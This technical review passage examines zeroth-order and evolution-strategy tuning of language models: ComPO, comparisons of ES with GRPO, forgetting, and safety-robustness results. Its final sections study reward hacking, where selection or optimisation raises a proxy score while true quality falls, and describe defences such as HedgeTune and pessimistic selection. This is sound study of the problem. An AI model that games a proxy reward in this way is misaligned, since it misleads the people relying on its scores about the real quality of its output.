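Infer-ZO makes each step faster but doesn't reduce the number of steps. At 93 milliseconds each, 20,000 steps take about half an hour. These timings are for computing the loss on existing texts. If the model first has to write long answers and a slow program has to score them, each step takes much longer, and Infer-ZO's overhead matters even less.

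### Learning from one-bit comparisons

All of these methods use the size of the difference between two scores. ComPO, which Chen, Chen and colleagues describe in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), uses only a comparison of which of two sets of weights is better. They presented it at NeurIPS in 2025 and later extended it.

Like DPO, ComPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, which can backfire when the two are similar. Suppose the preferred answer's probability falls from 0.020 to 0.010 and the rejected one's from 0.019 to 0.002. The ratio between them rises from about 1 to 5, which satisfies DPO's objective, but the model now gives the preferred answer half as often, and some of the lost probability may go to a worse answer. Chen and colleagues cite a case where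 training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" much more likely.

ComPO perturbs the weights and counts the result as better if the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. In the example above, the new weights would fail this test. Each perturbation zᵢ therefore gives a single bit, written yᵢ = −1 if it is better and +1 if not. ComPO then looks for the direction g that agrees best with all the bits, by maximising

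Σ yᵢ (zᵢ · g)

over vectors g with a length of at most 1, and moves the weights the opposite way.

In the earlier example at (1, 1), a small step in direction (1, 1) raises the loss and one in direction (1, −1) lowers it. The bits are +1 and −1, and the sum of yᵢzᵢ is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2). The estimated direction is therefore (0, 1), while the true gradient points along (0.32, 0.95). Here, two bits give a good estimate of the gradient's direction but no information about its length.

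With billions of weights, one-bit comparisons would take far too many perturbations without further assumptions. The convergence proof for the basic method makes three:

- The comparisons are consistent with some underlying measure of quality, even though nobody can compute it.
- This measure changes smoothly with the weights.
- Its gradient is sparse, meaning that a small share of the weights accounts for most of it.

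Sparsity is a different assumption from low effective rank. It requires that only a few individual weights matter, whereas a single strongly curved direction can involve every weight in the model. Unlike the version in the proof, the practical version perturbs only the output layer and discards small entries of the estimated direction.

The extended version adds outputs from the current model, without any new preference labels. ComPO uses these outputs to estimate the KL divergence from a reference model and adjusts its step size to limit that divergence. The guarantee for the basic form of this method needs two more assumptions. The reference model has to cover the outputs of all models within the limit, and the rewards implied by the trained model have to rank typical pairs of answers accurately. Limiting KL divergence doesn't by itself ensure this coverage.

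Chen and colleagues report that ComPO improves on existing direct alignment methods in preference benchmarks, for models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma-2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families. The gains include length-controlled win rates, which correct for judges' tendency to favour longer answers. Changes in the probabilities of individual pairs were also consistent with less of the problem seen with DPO. However, ComPO was used alongside methods like DPO, which handled the clear pairs while ComPO handled the ambiguous ones. The benchmarks therefore don't show how much a model could improve from one-bit comparisons alone.

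ComPO also can't work through a service that returns only text, because it must compute the probabilities of two given answers before and after each perturbation to produce its single bit of feedback.

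## What do small models gain and lose when tuned this way?

Several groups have tuned language models with evolution strategies (ES) and compared the results with GRPO. Most of the models have between half a billion and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. ES clearly improves them on the training task. The groups disagree about whether ES beats GRPO and how much the models forget.

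### Gains on an arithmetic puzzle

Qiu and colleagues tuned seven models on Countdown, a task in which a model has to combine a few given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. They used the same settings for every ES run but searched for the best settings separately for each reinforcement learning run.

In the first version of their paper, ES raised the accuracy of the smallest model from 0.1% to 14.4%, while PPO and GRPO reached at most 0.5%. The version of February 2026 adds a second implementation of GRPO and a variant called Dr. GRPO. Accuracy in percent was:

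| Model | Before tuning | Best PPO or GRPO run, first implementation | Best run including the added baselines | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
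| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES still comes first for every model, but its lead on the smallest one has shrunk from 13.9 points to 0.9. Nearly all of the original gap on that model came from how GRPO was implemented. The lead on Qwen-2.5-3B is still 16.7 points.

The new version also reports large gains on two kinds of puzzle that the base models could hardly solve. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Sudoku rose from 2.5% to 69.5%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract pattern puzzles, rose from 0.2% to 29.5%. On mathematics, ES did about as well as reinforcement learning. Three ES versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 76.6% and 80.6% on MATH500, compared with 53.0% for the base model and 78.0% to 80.6% for three published models trained with PPO or GRPO variants.

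Very small models seem to need more perturbations per update. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with populations of 8 to 64 perturbations. After 300 updates, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's training reward was 3.5 points lower with a population of 16 than with 64, but the difference was only 0.5 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.3 for the 3-billion-parameter model. With a population of 8, the smallest model's reward fell between the 100th and the 300th update.

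### Why do the comparisons with GRPO disagree?

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, took the ES code of Qiu and colleagues and compared it with GRPO from a widely used library, verl. They trained two models on 200 examples from each of four tasks and recorded the highest validation accuracy of each run, in percent:

| Model and task | ES | GRPO |
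|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MATH | 59.1 | 63.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, OlympiadBench | 5.6 | 5.9 |

GRPO is ahead in seven of the eight rows. Abdi and colleagues write that ES stays within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO for both models, but the gap is 22.4 points for Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown.

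In that row, the two groups report similar scores for ES (15.2% and 16.8%) but very different ones for GRPO (37.6% and at most 14.9%), so the conflict is mostly about how well each group ran GRPO. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, both methods scored far higher in the tests by Abdi and colleagues than in those by Qiu and colleagues, which suggests that the evaluation or the length of training differed. Taking the best checkpoint of each run also raises the scores. Abdi and colleagues mention implementations, settings and evaluation as possible causes. They add that Countdown was the only task where ES and GRPO didn't peak after about the same number of updates, so the choice of when to stop could change the ranking.

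A later paper from the lab that developed this version of ES supports this explanation. In *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO with verl, as Abdi and colleagues had, and described ES and GRPO as similarly accurate on Countdown. They used Qwen-2.5-3B, the model on which Qiu and colleagues had found the largest lead for ES.

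Two other groups ranked ES and GRPO in opposite orders, by small margins. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) tuned Qwen3-4B on four tasks. After 100 iterations, ES was 6.8 points behind GRPO on chemistry questions and slightly ahead on the other tasks. After 300, it was ahead on all four by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation and found GRPO ahead by 1.2 to 1.4 points on average for three models trained on GSM8K. ES slightly lowered the average single-answer accuracy of the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 60.1% to 59.6%.

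Together, the results suggest that ES and GRPO raise accuracy on the training task about equally well. A decisive test would run both from the same code, with the same questions, stopping rule and effort spent tuning settings, and repeat every run several times.

### Forgetting

Training on one task can make a model worse at others. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. With ES, Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

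Abdi and colleagues also measured how far the weights had moved. After 500 iterations, the total change under ES was roughly a thousand times as large as under GRPO. GRPO left about 95% of the weights practically untouched, while ES changed nearly all of them. They conclude that these large, dense changes cause the forgetting. Their evidence is a correlation in one model, with one training task and one test of earlier abilities, as they partly acknowledge.

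Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in sequence and tested it on two others after each stage. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the ES model fell steadily from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model rose to 78.3%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. ES ran for 100 iterations per task in these experiments. When it ran for 300, accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped sharply as training went on.

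GRPO had no KL-divergence penalty in these experiments, so its stability on MMLU can't have come from one.

### Why do the weights move so far?

Hoy and colleagues explain the large changes as a random walk. Most directions in the space of weights hardly affect the reward, and ES drifts along them by chance. If the updates were nothing but random steps, the average squared distance from the original weights after T iterations would be

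α² · T · d / N,

where α is the learning rate, d the number of weights and N the population size. (T is not the tilt strength here.) Averaging N random perturbations gives a step with squared length α²d/N, and the squared lengths of independent steps add up.

Their own settings make it possible to check this. With α = 0.00075, N = 30 and about 4 billion weights, the formula gives these distances:

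| Total iterations | Random-walk formula | Measured for ES | Measured for GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The match is almost perfect, so nearly all the distance is noise. ES standardises the rewards, so its updates are just as long even when the rewards differ only by chance. GRPO, by contrast, gets no signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward.

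The distance is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned or lost. The ratio between the methods also varies a lot. Abdi and colleagues found a ratio of about a thousand, Hoy and colleagues found 87 to 107, and Ba and colleagues found 41 to 44.

A large random change to a model's weights can reduce its accuracy only a little. Hoy and colleagues moved the final models further in the direction each method had already changed them. Accuracy on MMLU and IFEval fell faster per unit of distance for GRPO than for ES, whose direction behaved much like a random one. They also averaged the ES and GRPO weights in different proportions and found no sharp drop in accuracy between the two models.

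Ba and colleagues took the changed weights in Qwen2.5-7B and reset the 93% that had moved least to their original values. Accuracy on the training task stayed about the same. But the other 7% accounted for 61% of the distance the weights had moved, so the reset removed much less than 93% of the drift.

### How much of the forgetting is avoidable?

If the random walk causes the forgetting, a larger population should reduce it, because N is in the denominator. Schweighofer and colleagues tested this with Qwen-2.5-3B, trained on 200 Countdown examples. They also tried a method called anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights back towards their original values after each update. In its simplest form, the pull is

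θ ← θ − αλ(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ are the original weights and λ sets the strength. With λ = 10, as in their tests, and a learning rate of 0.0005, as in the Countdown runs of Qiu and colleagues, each iteration removes 0.5% of the distance. By the same random-walk calculation, the drift then levels off at about the distance that ordinary ES covers in 100 iterations.

The changes in accuracy over three runs, in percentage points, with standard deviations in brackets, were:

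| Method | Countdown | HellaSwag | MMLU-Pro | Average of six earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES, population 30 | +45.3 (0.3) | −8.2 (9.0) | −6.5 (2.6) | −5.2 (4.7) |
| ES, population 128 | +48.6 (0.9) | +0.5 (2.0) | −2.4 (0.7) | −0.6 (1.9) |
| ES, population 256 | +48.4 (1.1) | +0.1 (1.7) | 0.0 (1.7) | +0.3 (1.8) |
| ES, population 30, anchored | +43.8 (0.7) | −0.7 (1.6) | −2.6 (0.9) | −1.0 (2.4) |

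Both remedies removed most of the loss. A population of 128 needs more than four times as many evaluations per iteration. Anchoring slowed training by only 1% to 2%, but it lowered the Countdown score by 1.5 points.

Schweighofer and colleagues also argue that "forgetting" is too strong a word, because lost accuracy often returns. In one run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8% over the first 300 iterations and returned to its original level by the end. But the three runs still ended with an average drop of 8.2 points, so a full recovery can't be typical. The standard deviation was 9.0, which means some runs lost much more than others. A user who trains a model once with a small population can't count on a small drop.

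GRPO also made a model much worse at GSM8K when Schweighofer and colleagues trained the model on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems. Across their combinations of models and tasks, though, the median change on earlier tasks was −2.5 points for ES with a population of 30 and +0.3 for GRPO.

Ba and colleagues, who aren't part of the lab that developed this ES method, found little forgetting. They trained three models on GSM8K for two epochs and tested them on five other tasks. Average single-answer accuracy on these tasks changed by +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points with ES, and by +0.7, +2.3 and +0.9 with GRPO. They attribute Abdi and colleagues' result to overfitting on a small training set.

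But Schweighofer and colleagues also trained on just 200 GSM8K examples and saw no marked forgetting on average, so a small training set isn't enough to cause forgetting. Ba and colleagues didn't train on Countdown, the task with the most forgetting in the other experiments. For now, the best-supported conclusion is that ES with a population of about 30 can damage earlier abilities on some training tasks, and that using a larger population, anchoring or stopping early prevents most of the damage. None of these studies tested whether ES weakens a model's safety training.

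### Making safety training more robust

Random perturbations can also help preserve safety training. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but compressing a model to save memory, or noise in its computations, can weaken this training. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use zeroth-order optimisation to make refusals more stable under such changes.

Their argument starts from the gap between the average loss of slightly perturbed models and the loss of the model itself:

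E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ),

where v is a random direction and ρ the size of the perturbation. Ordinary training lowers only the second term. A zeroth-order method evaluates the loss at perturbed weights, so it lowers the average over a neighbourhood and favours places where the loss is flat. Liu and colleagues first train the model with ordinary gradients for 100 steps and then add a few zeroth-order steps, restricted to the layers where disturbances weaken safety most.

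The measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. Three automatic checks decide what counts: two classifiers and a search for standard refusal phrases at the start of the answer. Averaged over the three checks, the rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent, were:

| Condition | Original model | After gradient training | After zeroth-order steps |
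|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 10.8 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Milder compression | 20.7 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Stronger compression | 34.7 | 23.8 | 19.1 |
| Noise in the weights | 22.4 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| Milder noise in the activations | 21.1 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| Stronger noise in the activations | 31.5 | 24.5 | 22.3 |

Gradient training accounted for most of the improvement in every case. The zeroth-order steps added 4.7 points under stronger compression but only 0.4 under noise in the weights, where one of the three checks got slightly worse (from 14.7% to 15.6%). Without layer selection, they made no difference under the same noise. General ability was unchanged. The extra stage took 152 seconds after 1,147 seconds of gradient training and used about a third as much memory.

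Liu and colleagues compared ten zeroth-order steps with ten more gradient steps to test whether extra training alone would have helped as much. The zeroth-order steps led to lower attack success rates under all the disturbances. This is surprising because ten random directions in a space of billions of dimensions contain almost no information about the gradient. It would be useful to also compare them with ten random steps of the same length, chosen without using the loss.

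The tests cover compression and random noise. They don't show that the model would withstand somebody who deliberately retrains it to comply.

### Can an agent learn beyond its own limits?

Self-improving agents usually collect their own successful attempts and train on them. If every attempt at a question fails, they have no successes to train on, and reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward has a gradient of zero. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Capability Boundary*, call this limit the capability boundary and try to cross it with random perturbations.

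Their agents answer research questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. For each difficult question, the method works as follows:

1. Add a small set of extra weights (a LoRA module) to the model for this question alone.
2. Perturb the extra weights in several random directions and run the whole agent with each version.
3. Compute a loss for each run, compare it with the loss of the unperturbed agent, and update the extra weights by a one-sided zeroth-order estimate.
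4. Save runs with a correct answer or a sufficiently low loss.
5. Fine-tune the agent on the saved runs in the ordinary way, and repeat.

The loss in step 3 gives the search a direction. It measures how improbable the reference answer is under the model when that answer replaces the agent's own at the end of a run. Suppose the correct answer has three tokens. After one run, the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, for an average loss of 1.54. After another, in which the agent found a useful page, all three have a probability of 0.9, and the average loss is 0.11. Both runs might still end in a wrong answer and get a reward of zero, but the lower loss shows that the second is better.

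Liu, Fan and colleagues report that the method finds substantially more successful runs, especially on difficult questions, and that the final agent does better than agents trained on runs from stronger models such as GPT.

These results would show that the method is useful, but the claim in the title is stronger. The boundary between tasks the agent can and cannot solve depends on how many attempts it makes. If it fails 16 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). The fair baseline would give the original agent as many complete runs as the perturbation search used, then train it on its successes in the same way.

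The advantage may also come from the loss and have little to do with the zeroth-order method. The gradient in reinforcement learning vanishes only because all failed runs get the same reward. GRPO could avoid this by using the probability of the reference answer as its reward, since failed runs would then get different rewards.

The search optimises a separate module against one known answer, so it could make that answer more likely without improving the research that leads to it. Checking whether the evidence in the saved runs supports their answers would reveal this. The method also needs the reference answers and the model's output probabilities, so it doesn't steer by scores alone.

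### New abilities, or rare ones made common?

The usual test for new abilities is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If tuning only makes rare correct answers more common, the base model should catch up as k grows. If the tuned model still solves more problems at large k, it may have learned something new.

By this test, ES does better than GRPO. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, from the same lab as the original ES work, the base model never overtook the ES model at any k, while it overtook several models trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the paper counts the problems that each tuned model solved and the base model didn't, and the reverse:

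| Test | Gained with ES | Lost with ES | Gained with Dr. GRPO | Lost with Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

Ba and colleagues found the same pattern. Their GRPO models trained on GSM8K fell below the base model at both k = 16 and k = 32 in 15 of 18 comparisons, while ES raised the average at both values for all three models.

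Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. One of the clearest gains was on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, where ES raised the pass@32 of Llama-3.2-3B from 90.4% to 95.5%. Random guessing would score 99.99%, so a higher pass@32 on such a test can simply mean that the model varies its guesses more.

Answers to competition mathematics problems are harder to guess, but the gains there were small. With 32 samples per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model tuned with ES solved one more problem than its base model on each of three tests and the same number on a fourth.

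The gained problems in the table needn't reflect new abilities either. If the base model solves a problem 0.3% of the time, it has only a 32% chance of solving it at least once in 128 samples. A success rate of 3% raises that chance to 98%, so the problem would probably count as gained. Chance alone would produce about as many losses as gains, so the 84 gains and 24 losses with ES show that some success rates rose, but not that any rose from zero.

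The same applies to Countdown, where Qwen-2.5-0.5B went from 0.1% to 14.4%. If the untuned model had the same 0.1% chance of success on every problem, it would also reach about 14.4% by sampling about 155 answers per problem and having a perfect checker pick out any correct one. Part of the increase may also come from writing answers in the required format, as Gan and Isola found for some of their perturbed models.

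The rewards also limit how much a model can learn, because they alone determine the final weights once the random seeds are fixed. A run with 300 iterations and 30 perturbations per iteration uses 9,000 rewards. If each reward is the number of correct answers out of 200, they contain at most 69,000 bits in total, or about 9 kilobytes. This is enough to select or refine a procedure, but not to add much knowledge, so the model must rely mainly on what it learned in pretraining.

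Still, tuning can combine skills the base model already has into outputs it would almost never produce. In the problem with twenty independent choices, the base model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, so it gets all twenty right only about once in a million draws. Raising the chance for each choice to 90% makes a fully correct output about 127,000 times as likely.

Two measurements would help to decide between these explanations:

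- Draw many more samples from the base model on the problems that only the tuned model solves, using tasks where guessing doesn't help. No successes in 10,000 draws would put the base rate below about 0.03%. A tuned model that solves such a problem 30% of the time would then have raised its rate at least a thousandfold.
- Take correct solutions from the tuned model and compute how likely the base model was to take each step. If every step was reasonably likely, tuning made existing skills more reliable. If a solution depends on a step that the base model would take once in a billion tries, and no more likely step would do the same job, there is a good case for calling the ability new.

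## What happens when the score is only a stand-in for what people want?

Few people can put an exact number on what makes an answer good, so most scores are approximations. A reward model learns from a limited number of human judgements, and unit tests check a program on a limited set of inputs. The score a method optimises is the proxy score, and the quality it stands for is the true score. In reward hacking, further optimisation raises the proxy score while the true score falls. A method that uses only scores optimises whatever score someone supplies, including any mistakes in it.

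### How selection finds a scorer's mistakes

Suppose a scorer rates 999 in 1,000 answers perfectly, but the remaining one is worthless and gets the top mark. Best-of-N returns a worthless answer if at least one appears among the N draws, which has probability 1 − 0.999^N. If the quality of the other answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the averages are:

| N | Chance of returning a worthless answer | Average proxy score | Average true score |
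|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The true score peaks at N = 31 draws, and at 1,000 draws it is lower than for a single random answer. A user who sees only the proxy score would think the answers were still improving.

Retraining on the best samples can have the same effect with fewer draws. If TopIFT keeps the best tenth in each round and the model learns the selected distribution perfectly, the share of worthless answers rises from 0.1% to 1%, 10% and then 100% over three rounds.

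### Choosing how hard to search

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. It defines hacking for any method with a setting, such as N, that raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence from the base model. Hacking occurs if the average true score falls once the setting passes some threshold, while the proxy score and divergence keep rising. In the example above, the threshold is N = 31.

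Their main theorem covers a class of methods that includes best-of-N. As the setting increases, the average true score either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. This allows the score to rise steadily, fall from the start, or rise and then fall, so the theorem doesn't show that hacking must happen, although its title calls hacking inevitable.

The theorem is also too broad as stated, because it allows any bounded, non-negative true score. It fails, for example, when the good answers are those that the scorer ranks between the 90th and 99th percentiles, plus those in the top 0.01%. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 9% of the time for N = 1, 70% for N = 20, 10% for N = 1,000 and 99% for N = 50,000. The conclusion does hold for best-of-N if the true score changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. This assumption seems reasonable for many scorers, but users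 should check it.

Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem in an algorithm called HedgeTune, which finds the best setting from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It first converts each proxy score into a rank u between 0 and 1. For best-of-N, it then looks for the N at which

∫ r(u) · (1 + N · ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0,

where r(u) is the average true score at rank u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The left-hand side is the rate at which the average true score changes with N. The factor 1 + N · ln u is negative for ranks below e^(−1/N) and positive above, so a larger N shifts probability from the lower ranks to the higher ones. At N = 31, the dividing line is at the 97th percentile. Moving more probability above it no longer helps, because the worthless answers at the very top cancel out the gain.

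Soft best-of-N picks one of the N draws at random, favouring those with better scores. For this method, HedgeTune keeps N fixed and adjusts the tilt strength T until the proxy rank and the true score have zero covariance among the returned answers. At that point, a higher proxy score no longer goes with higher quality.

They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-N with a random number of draws (one plus a Poisson variable). Its single parameter can vary smoothly. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its output distribution is within 0.007 nats of the target distribution with the same average proxy score.

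In one of their experiments, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. An established reward model, AlpacaRM, supplied the true scores, and models with 44 million parameters learned proxy scores from its preferences. In some runs, a random 25% of the preference labels were wrong. Where hacking appeared, tuning N or T reached the highest true score. Some proxy scores matched the true score so poorly that it was best not to select among the answers at all.

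HedgeTune's main limitation is that it needs true scores for its one-time calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model acting as a judge or from a reward model that takes too much computation for everyday use. This can keep the everyday scorer from doing much worse than the more demanding one, but any mistakes the two share will remain.

### Why rare good answers make errors worse

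A scorer can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the answers that matter most. Huang and colleagues measure its error by ε², the mean squared difference between proxy and true scores over answers from the base model. They then ask how close any method can come to a better distribution with average coverage ratio C. For any method, there is a case in which the average true score falls short by at least

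¼ · √(C · ε²).

No amount of computation can remove this gap. With ε² = 0.001, as in the example above, the bound is 0.03 for C = 16, 0.08 for C = 100 and 0.25 for C = 1,000.

A simplified version of the argument explains the square root. Take two groups of answers, each with probability 1/C under the base model, and give every answer the same proxy score. One group is better than all other answers by δ, but the scores don't indicate which. In at least one of the two cases, any method therefore has at most a 50% chance of choosing the better group, and loses at least δ/2 on average. The scorer is wrong by δ on only 1/C of the answers, so its mean squared error is ε² = δ²/C, which gives δ = √(C · ε²). For the same ε, the possible loss is therefore larger when good answers are rarer.

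This bound applies to every method that relies on the same scores. For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the shortfall. For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

C/N + √(N · ε²).

As N grows, the first term, the risk of missing good answers, falls, while the second, the risk of finding overrated ones, rises. Suppose the scorer overrates a group of answers with total probability 1/N by δ. Best-of-N then finds an answer from that group about 63% of the time. The average squared error ε² is δ²/N, so δ = √(N · ε²). For ε² = 0.001 and N = 100, the expected loss is about 0.2, twice the loss from the worthless answers in the first example. A scorer that is moderately wrong about 1% of answers can therefore cause a larger loss than one that is completely wrong about 0.1%.

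Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N has a worst-case error proportional to ε^(2/3), while the general limit is proportional to ε. When ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times larger. Best-of-N comes close to the limit in the special case where the coverage ratio is about equally high for all the desired answers. This is true of tasks where answers are either right or wrong, because the ideal distribution keeps the correct answers in their original proportions.

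### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, assumes that very high scores may be mistakes. With r̂(s) for the proxy reward, it samples from

p(s) = L(s) · max(0, (r̂(s) − λ)/β),

where β sets the degree of pessimism and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This distribution maximises the average proxy reward minus β · (C − 1)/2, where C is its own average coverage ratio. The penalty therefore applies directly to the quantity that magnifies scoring errors.

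An answer's weight grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds λ, whereas in the usual target distribution it grows exponentially with reward. Huang and colleagues note that in some cases the exponential version does not achieve the best possible guarantee at any tilt strength.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the weights max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) average to 1 over these answers.
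3. Go through a second set of N draws and accept each answer with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
4. Return the first accepted answer, or one extra draw if there is none.

These steps use only samples and scores, not output probabilities.

In the example with worthless answers, β = 0.01 gives a largest weight of about 14, so the method accepts one answer in 14 draws on average. It returns a worthless answer 1.4% of the time, and its average true score is 0.94, the same as best-of-31. Extra computation can't raise the share of worthless answers above 1.4%.

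With β = ε/√C, the method reaches the general limit up to a constant factor. But users usually don't know ε or C for a new prompt, so they must tune β on tasks with known answers. The theory also requires bounded scores, and the scorer's error is measured separately for each prompt. The true score can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level.

In the experiments, Huang and colleagues used four reward models and up to 8,192 draws per question. For the base model Phi-3-Mini, the changes in accuracy compared with a single answer were, in percent:

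| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

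With the smallest reward model, selecting from thousands of answers to school mathematics problems gave worse results than not selecting. Pessimism prevented that loss and did better in eight of the twelve comparisons. But most of the differences are within the margin of error, about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 to 6 for the other tests. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. A smaller N might have removed much of the difference.

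Pessimism also holds back excellent answers when the scorer is right. Sriraman and Block developed a variant of best-of-N that provably removes hacking when the goal is to win comparisons with the base model, but they warn that it may be too conservative in practice. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adapts its caution to the scores, behaving like best-of-N when extreme scores are rare and more conservatively when they are common. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the estimated rewards of answers that look unlike familiar data, which could preserve good answers with high scores as long as they aren't unusual.

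A separate safety check doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies selection among answers that pass a check based on a learned safety score. If 1% of the passing answers are actually unsafe, and all of these are spread evenly through the most helpful tenth, then a tenth of that group is unsafe. Choosing the most helpful of ten passing answers then returns an unsafe one about 6.5% of the time.

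### What a limit on KL divergence can do

Another common precaution is to limit how far the model moves from the base model. When rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues for the largest possible gain in average reward reduces to

σ · √(2 · KL).

With σ = 1, a divergence of 2 nats can raise the average reward by at most 2, and doubling that gain takes a divergence of 8 nats. Earlier work proved this square-root relationship only as an upper limit, and only under an assumption about the distribution of rewards. The new formula is exact for any distribution.

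It also covers the case where the proxy reward r̃ differs from the true reward r. If a model follows the target distribution for the proxy, its gain in true reward is the covariance, over base-model answers, between

r and exp(T · r̃) / (average of exp(T · r̃)).

An answer that the scorer overrates by δ thus gets an extra factor of exp(T · δ). In the earlier three-output example, where A costs 2, B costs 1 and C costs 0, let the scorer mistake 1% of the A outputs for C. The results are:

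| Tilt strength | Average proxy cost | Average true cost | True cost with a correct scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 1.87 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| T = 2 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 1.17 |
| T = 5 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

At T = 5, the proxy cost has almost disappeared, but 46% of the outputs are overrated A's. The loss compared with a correct scorer is 0.89, up from 0.15 at T = 2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe this gap as growing exponentially with T and the size of the error. Exponential growth describes the weights well, but the gap has to level off when the true score is bounded.

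The earlier finding that best-of-N comes close to the limit is from a paper that used the same reward for selection and evaluation and included no experiments on reward hacking. Best-of-N is therefore very efficient at raising the proxy score per nat, but this helps only to the extent that the proxy matches what people want.

Averaging several reward models can reduce the problem. If their errors are independent and average to zero, the error of the averaged score shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. In the example, if only one of ten scorers makes the mistake, the average overrates those outputs by 0.2 instead of 2. At T = 5, the extra factor is 2.7 instead of about 22,000. But if all ten make the same mistake, averaging doesn't help. Shared mistakes are a realistic concern because developers often train the models in an ensemble from the same base model.

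The covariance formula can also help users choose a reward model. They can score a sample of base-model answers with each candidate and with a trusted scorer, then calculate, without any training, which candidate would lead to the largest true gain.

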